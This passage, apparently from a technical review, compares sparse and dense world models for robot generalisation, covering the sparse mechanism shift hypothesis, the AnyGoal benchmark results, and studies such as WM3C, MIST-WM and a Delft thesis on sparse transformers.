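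Perry and colleagues suggest that the number of mechanisms that shift depends on how detailed the description is. In a complete physical description, the laws never change, so no mechanism shifts. In a very simple description, almost every mechanism shifts, because each depends on many causes that it omits. They expect sparse shifts at a level of detail somewhere in between.

### What could refute the hypothesis

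The hypothesis is hard to refute because researchers can choose how to describe the system. Its wording already allows exceptions, and anyone who finds a shift in many mechanisms can say that the change wasn't small. They can also add a variable for whatever changed. In the extreme case, a single variable for the model's current environment, with arrows to every mechanism, turns any shift into a change in one value.

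Evidence that a shift is sparse has to come from the number of mechanisms that change. Showing that fewer change under the true graph than under its rivals isn't enough, because Perry and colleagues' proof implies that the true graph never has more changes than its rivals, whether the shift is sparse or dense. They concede that sparsity is "not easily verifiable".

A fair test would fix the variables, the time step and the adjustable parameters before anyone looked at the new environments. It would also use environments not designed for the test, such as a hundred kitchens where the same robot works. With enough data, slight differences between kitchens would be detectable in nearly every mechanism, so counting them all would make every shift look dense. It would be more useful to measure how much of the lost accuracy the robot's model regains when it refits only two or three mechanisms.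 If it usually had to refit most of them, the hypothesis would be false for that robot and that choice of variables.

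## Tests across tasks: sparse models against dense ones

Papers on world models use "generalisation" for success under at least four kinds of change. For example, a robot that has learned to push three pucks into a corner could face a starting arrangement absent from the recordings, a fourth puck, or a newly waxed puck. It could also get a new goal, such as moving round the pucks without touching them, while the physics stays the same.

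The coverage argument applies directly to new arrangements. It also applies to new goals, because a new goal leads the robot into combinations of states and commands that it didn't encounter under the old one. A sparse model should predict these well if each mechanism's own inputs are familiar, although the robot still has to find a new plan. Handling a fourth puck takes more than sparsity, because the model must also apply the same mechanism to every puck. After waxing, the number of changed mechanisms matters rather than the sparsity of the graph.

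### Familiar parts, unfamiliar goals

AnyGoal, the benchmark that Nam and colleagues built, tests new goals under unchanged physics. They train each model on recordings of an expert pursuing one goal, then test it on other goals without further training. The benchmark has four base tasks and eight variants, with 400 recorded episodes for each variant:

- **TwoRoom:** an agent passes through a gap between two rooms. In the variant, it follows a triangular route.
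- **Push-T:** an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. In the variants, it steers round the block (Avoid-T), places the block upside down over the target to form a plus sign (Stack-T), or pushes it away from the target (Anti-goal).
- **Insert-Peg:** an arm puts a peg into a slot. In the variants, it moves round the box without touching the peg (Avoid-Peg), or pulls the peg out and carries it elsewhere (Extract-Peg).
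- **Cube:** a gripper picks up a cube and puts it down. In the variants, the gripper turns as it moves between points without handling the cube (Cube-Hop), or holds the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces (Cube-Diagonal).

To check that the variants contained only familiar parts, Nam and colleagues compared each position, angle and command with the training data separately. At least 99 per cent of the test values had to lie within the training range, except for angles that wrap round. At least 95 per cent also had to pass two tests of how typical they were, based on distance from the training average and the number of training values nearby. Every variant passed. The researchers also combined the action, agent and objects into one list of up to 33 numbers to estimate how much of each variant consisted of rare combinations.

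These checks don't establish the premise that the coverage argument relies on. The effect of a gripper squeezing a cube depends on where the gripper is relative to the cube, so the contact can be new even when both positions are familiar. In Cube-Diagonal the grip is new, so even a model with the correct graph would receive unfamiliar inputs.

### Prediction and planning from true states

A model that works from images can fail because it infers the wrong state from them or because it has learned the wrong dynamics. Nam and colleagues isolated the dynamics by training three predictors that received the true state. Two were transformers that differed in how they took the action as input, and the third was a small generative model.

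The goal in each planning problem was a state that the recording had reached 25 steps later. The planner compared 300 sequences of 25 actions, refined them over 30 rounds, carried out the result and could then plan once more. The table shows planning success averaged over the three predictors. Each error ratio is the squared error of predictions five simulator steps ahead on the variant, divided by the same error on its base task.

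| Variant | Handles an object? | Success, base task | Success, variant | Error ratios, transformers | Error ratio, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom route | No | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.05 and 1.03 | 0.01 |
| Avoid-T | No | 91.3% | 99.6% | 1.19 and 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Avoid-Peg | No | 72.2% | 87.3% | 1.45 and 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Cube-Hop | No | 25.3% | 77.3% | 14 and 30 | 0.06 |
| Stack-T | Yes | 91.3% | 64.0% | 476 and 116 | 70 |
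| Anti-goal | Yes | 91.3% | 79.3% | 52 and 13 | 20 |
| Extract-Peg | Yes | 72.2% | 20.4% | 54 and 20 | 3.6 |
| Cube-Diagonal | Yes | 25.3% | 16.2% | 940 and 1,026 | 0.58 |

Planning held up or improved in all four free-space variants. In all four variants that involved handling an object, it got worse, and the transformers' errors rose by one to three orders of magnitude.

The ratios can be misleading, however. The generative model's ratio on Cube-Diagonal looks good because its error on the base task was already about a thousand times larger than the transformers'. If all three models' errors use the same scale, they were similar on Cube-Diagonal, between 0.03 and 0.05.

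The success rates also depend on how hard each task is. Planning improved on Cube-Hop even though the transformers' errors rose. To succeed on the base task, the robot has to bring both the gripper and the cube within 4 centimetres of their goals, but in Cube-Hop the cube is already in place. Pulling out a peg may be harder to plan than inserting one, even with a perfect model. Planning with the true simulator would show how much of the drop comes from the learned dynamics.

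### The same goals from camera images

Nam and colleagues also tested five models that work from images. Three predict a learned or pretrained summary of the next image, and the other two generate the image itself. On Avoid-T, where planning from true states almost never failed, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 84.7 per cent on the base task to 27.3 per cent. DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder, fell from 74.0 to 11.3 per cent. An encoder can misread a new arrangement of familiar objects, so a model may go wrong before it predicts anything.

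Planning success can also fall when the images are familiar. The TwoRoom variant changes only the agent's position, so it contains no new kinds of image. LeWorldModel's prediction error there was only 8 per cent higher than on the base task, yet its planning success fell from 89.3 to 80.7 per cent. Besides accurate predictions, a planner needs the distances between the model's internal states to reflect how far the agent is from its goal.

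One image model, Sensorimotor World Model, did not get worse on Avoid-T. It has nearly the same architecture as LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to predict the action taken between two consecutive states, which discourages it from discarding the effects of actions. Its success was 84.7 per cent on Push-T and 85.3 per cent on Avoid-T, so a different training objective seems to have prevented the failure without any sparsity prior. Its success still fell to 32.0 per cent on Stack-T.

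None of the eight models had a sparsity prior. The difference between free motion and contact fits the argument for local structure, because free motion needs few inputs and the recordings probably cover them. But contact may also be harder for other reasons, such as sudden changes in velocity, and AnyGoal has not yet compared a sparse model with a dense one.

### Sparse predictors for separate tasks

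Sparsity can belong to a task instead of the dynamics. One task may need only puck 1's position and another only puck 3's. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, studied learners that use the same features for many tasks and fit a separate linear predictor for each. Let $W$ be the best weights on the true features. If the learner has a linear mixture of those features, described by a matrix $L$, the best weights become

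$$\hat W=WL^{-1}.$$

When $L$ only reorders and rescales the features, $\hat W$ has as many zeros as $W$, but other mixtures usually replace zeros with nonzero weights. Suppose the answer to a task is puck 1's position, $z_1$, and the learner has the rotated features $u=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$. Since $z_1=(u-v)/\sqrt2$, the predictor needs two weights instead of one.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, without a penalty or limit on the weights, the learner makes the same predictions from either set of features. When the learner is limited to one weight, it can still give the exact answer from the separate features but not from the mixed ones.

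In a simulation, they tested both sets of features with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero, and an L2 penalty, which only shrinks them. L1 with separate features did clearly better than the other combinations only when about 5 per cent of the features mattered and there were very few examples. With more examples, all the combinations performed similarly. In a test on photographs, with 16,000 features and at most 25 labelled images per task, a moderate amount of sparsity left accuracy on new tasks unchanged, and more sparsity reduced it.

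A variety of sparse tasks can also help a learner find separate features. The theorem requires that, for each feature, the tasks that don't use it must between them use all the others. Three tasks that use features 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 meet this condition. The condition fails if every task that uses feature 2 also uses feature 1. In experiments on images of simple shapes, the method recovered the features even when they were strongly correlated. The tasks involved predicting labels, with no actions or dynamics, so the results support sparse use of a representation, not sparse world models in general.

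### A world model divided by words

Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, tested new combinations of verbs and objects. A robot that has learned "pick-place ball" and "pull puck" should need little practice to learn "pick-place puck". Their model, WM3C, divides the hidden state into blocks, one for each part of the instruction. Block $c_i$ follows

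$$c_{i,t}\sim p(c_{i,t}\mid l_i,s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $l_i$ is the verb or the object. They prove that a learner can separate the blocks if, among other conditions, each part of the instruction takes enough different values. A block of four numbers needs at least five, such as five different objects.

In this formula, each block depends on the whole previous state, so the graph from one state to the next can be dense. The sparsity prior applies instead to learned masks that determine which hidden variables the model uses to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. The policy receives only the variables selected for predicting the reward.

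Wang and Huang trained the model on 18 simulated robot tasks and gave it 250,000 steps of practice on each of nine new ones. On the seven tasks that recombined familiar words, it generally succeeded more often than DreamerV3, the dense world model they built it on. Results were mixed on the two tasks with an unfamiliar word.

WM3C differed from DreamerV3 in more than its masks. Its instructions were divided into words, and it had separate modules and extra training terms that tied each block to its word. It also adapted only part of its network to each new task, whereas DreamerV3 adjusted all its weights. The comparison supports the design as a whole, but the masks may have contributed only a small part of the gain.

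### Keeping what a task needs

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a mask on its own. Its model, MIST-WM, also starts from DreamerV3 and learns a mask for each task. Training favors a mask that keeps the information needed to predict rewards and identify the task, while an L1 penalty encourages it to drop the rest. The policy receives only the information that the mask keeps. The agent also seeks out informative experiences, such as lifting two cubes of different weights, and a curriculum directs it to the tasks that its model predicts worst.

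In one test, the agent learned to unlock a door, open a drawer, close a tap and pull a handle, then had to learn to open a door and close a drawer. In another, it had to push a coffee cup, although neither "coffee" nor "push" had appeared in training. MIST-WM did better than the dense models in both tests. It usually did better on simpler control tasks as well, but TD-MPC2, another dense world model, beat it on a difficult reaching task.

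Feng and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Each removal made results worse, and on new tasks, removing the mask did the most harm of any change to the world model. This is better evidence for sparsity than the comparison with DreamerV3 because the rest of the method stayed in place. But the mask hides variables from the policy and doesn't remove arrows between them, so its benefit resembles that of dropping irrelevant variables in Causal Dynamics Learning.

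The formal definition behind the mask may leave out variables the robot needs. It includes only the variables that directly affect the reward and those that affect them one step earlier. Suppose the reward depends on puck 3, only puck 2 can hit puck 3, and only puck 1 can hit puck 2. The definition includes pucks 2 and 3 but omits puck 1, which the robot has to hit first. Feng and colleagues describe the learned mask as a practical substitute for the definition, so the mask won't necessarily omit such variables. In a block-stacking task, though, the learned variables did not capture whether the gripper was open or closed, which a robot needs to know to stack blocks.

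### Two transformers on a grid

The most closely matched comparison of sparse and dense dynamics here is in Ebersberger's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Using Sparse Transformers as World Models to Improve Generalization*. Ebersberger trained two transformers with the same architecture and main settings to predict what happens when an agent turns or moves forward in a nine-by-nine grid with walls. Each cell was a token, and one more token represented the reward.

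The sparse version penalized attention between different tokens and set attention weights below 0.1 to zero. With 82 tokens, 6,724 links are possible. A turn needs only 82, one from each token to itself. A forward move needs two more, between the agent's cell and the one in front.

Ebersberger trained the models on recordings from a few grids and tested them on ten new ones, repeating each experiment ten times. A prediction counted as correct only if every cell and the reward were right. When trained on 20 per cent of the possible recordings from four grids, the sparse transformer got 80 per cent of its predictions right on the new grids and the dense one got 69 per cent. The sparse transformer's results also varied much less between runs. The two did about equally well on held-out recordings from the training grids. Sparsity therefore helped with new arrangements of walls, as expected from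 the coverage argument.

With recordings from more grids, the dense transformer caught up, and an image-processing network that favours nearby cells did best. All the datasets were small. A grid has at most 49 open cells, four directions and three actions, so even complete recordings of 16 grids contain fewer than 9,500 transitions.

A stronger penalty raised accuracy to about 71 per cent with very little data, but accuracy then levelled off at about 85 per cent even with much more data. This fits the earlier argument that deleting a real dependency does lasting harm.

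Most cells stay the same after a move, so the sparse transformer might have outperformed the dense one by learning to copy them. Ebersberger tested this by giving every cell a different code in the next state, so that copying no longer worked. Accuracy did not change significantly. This makes the result more convincing than that of the tabletop-pushing study, where much of the gated model's lead came from predicting that still boxes would not move. But Ebersberger chose the grid world because its dependencies are sparse, supplied the cells to the model, and tested only one-step predictions, not planning.

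### Dense models with more tasks and data

The main alternative to a sparsity prior is to train a dense model on far more experience. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dreamer models as progressing from simple control tasks to many domains with one general method. It also describes large pretrained models used as simulators: Meta's V-JEPA 2 for planning robot movements, Google DeepMind's Genie for generating interactive environments, and NVIDIA's Cosmos for robots and other physical systems.

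An agent can succeed on many tasks without generalising between them. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, uses the same settings for very different tasks but learns each one separately. Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang trained a single TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. This shows that one dense model can learn many kinds of dynamics, but its scores on those tasks don't measure how well it would do on a new task.

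Varied training tasks can still address the problem that AnyGoal exposes. If the recordings show an agent both pushing a block and steering around it, the agent's position no longer determines its action, and the model has to learn what actions do. The recordings also cover more of the combinations that a dense model needs. The shrinking gap in the Delft thesis suggests that sparsity and varied data can substitute for each other.

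A sparse model should keep an advantage when there are many objects, because no dataset can cover every arrangement of them. But as with the ring of cells, we can't tell from the number of possible arrangements how many a large neural network needs in its training data.

WM3C and MIST-WM both outperformed DreamerV3, but only on a limited number of robot tasks. These results don't show whether a sparsity prior would still help a model trained on as much data as Genie or Cosmos. Testing that would require training sparse and dense versions at several scales, with parameter count, data and computing time matched at each scale. It is hard to piece together an answer from separate papers because evaluation is fragmented, which Zidan and colleagues list among the field's persistent problems.

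### What a fair test has to hold constant

Many comparisons change the input along with the sparsity. A model that receives separate objects has an advantage over one that has to divide an image into objects itself. In the SPARTAN experiments, Lei and colleagues also gave the dense transformer object masks, so the masks can't explain why SPARTAN was more robust.

The two models should also have a similar number of parameters and be tuned equally. Sparse methods usually add settings to tune, and the Delft model had three extra ones. Trying many penalty strengths and reporting the one that does best on the new tasks gives the sparse model information about those tasks that the dense model lacks.

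Finally, the environments should include some that nobody chose for their sparsity, such as a robot whose joints all affect one another. A sparsity prior is more useful if it does little harm in those environments. The table shows how far each comparison meets these conditions.

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed besides the sparsity prior | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebersberger | Inputs, architecture, main settings, data | Nothing | Grid world chosen for its sparsity |
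| Lachapelle and colleagues, simulation | Features, data | Nothing | Simulated data, with sparsity varied |
| Wang and Huang | Underlying world model | Word labels, modules, extra training terms, method of adaptation | Robot tasks named by a verb and an object |
| Feng and colleagues, mask removed | Rest of the method | Nothing | Robot and control benchmarks |
| Lei and colleagues, objects removed | Object masks | Nothing beyond the attention design | Two simple simulators and real traffic |
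| Tabletop pushing | Data, and size in one test | Separate treatment of boxes, predicted changes, movement labels | Table where most boxes stay still |
| Causal Dynamics Learning, planning | Planner | Shorter state | Environments with irrelevant variables added |

AnyGoal would allow a fairer test. A researcher could train its true-state transformers with and without SPARTAN's switches, using the same recordings and amount of tuning, and test both on all eight variants. If the coverage argument is right and the recordings cover the relevant combinations of gripper position, angle and command, the switches should clearly help on Cube-Hop, where the gripper moves freely but the dense transformers' errors rose 14- and 30-fold. They should help much less on Cube-Diagonal, where the grip itself is new. If they helped just as much there, coverage of familiar inputs could not be the whole explanation.
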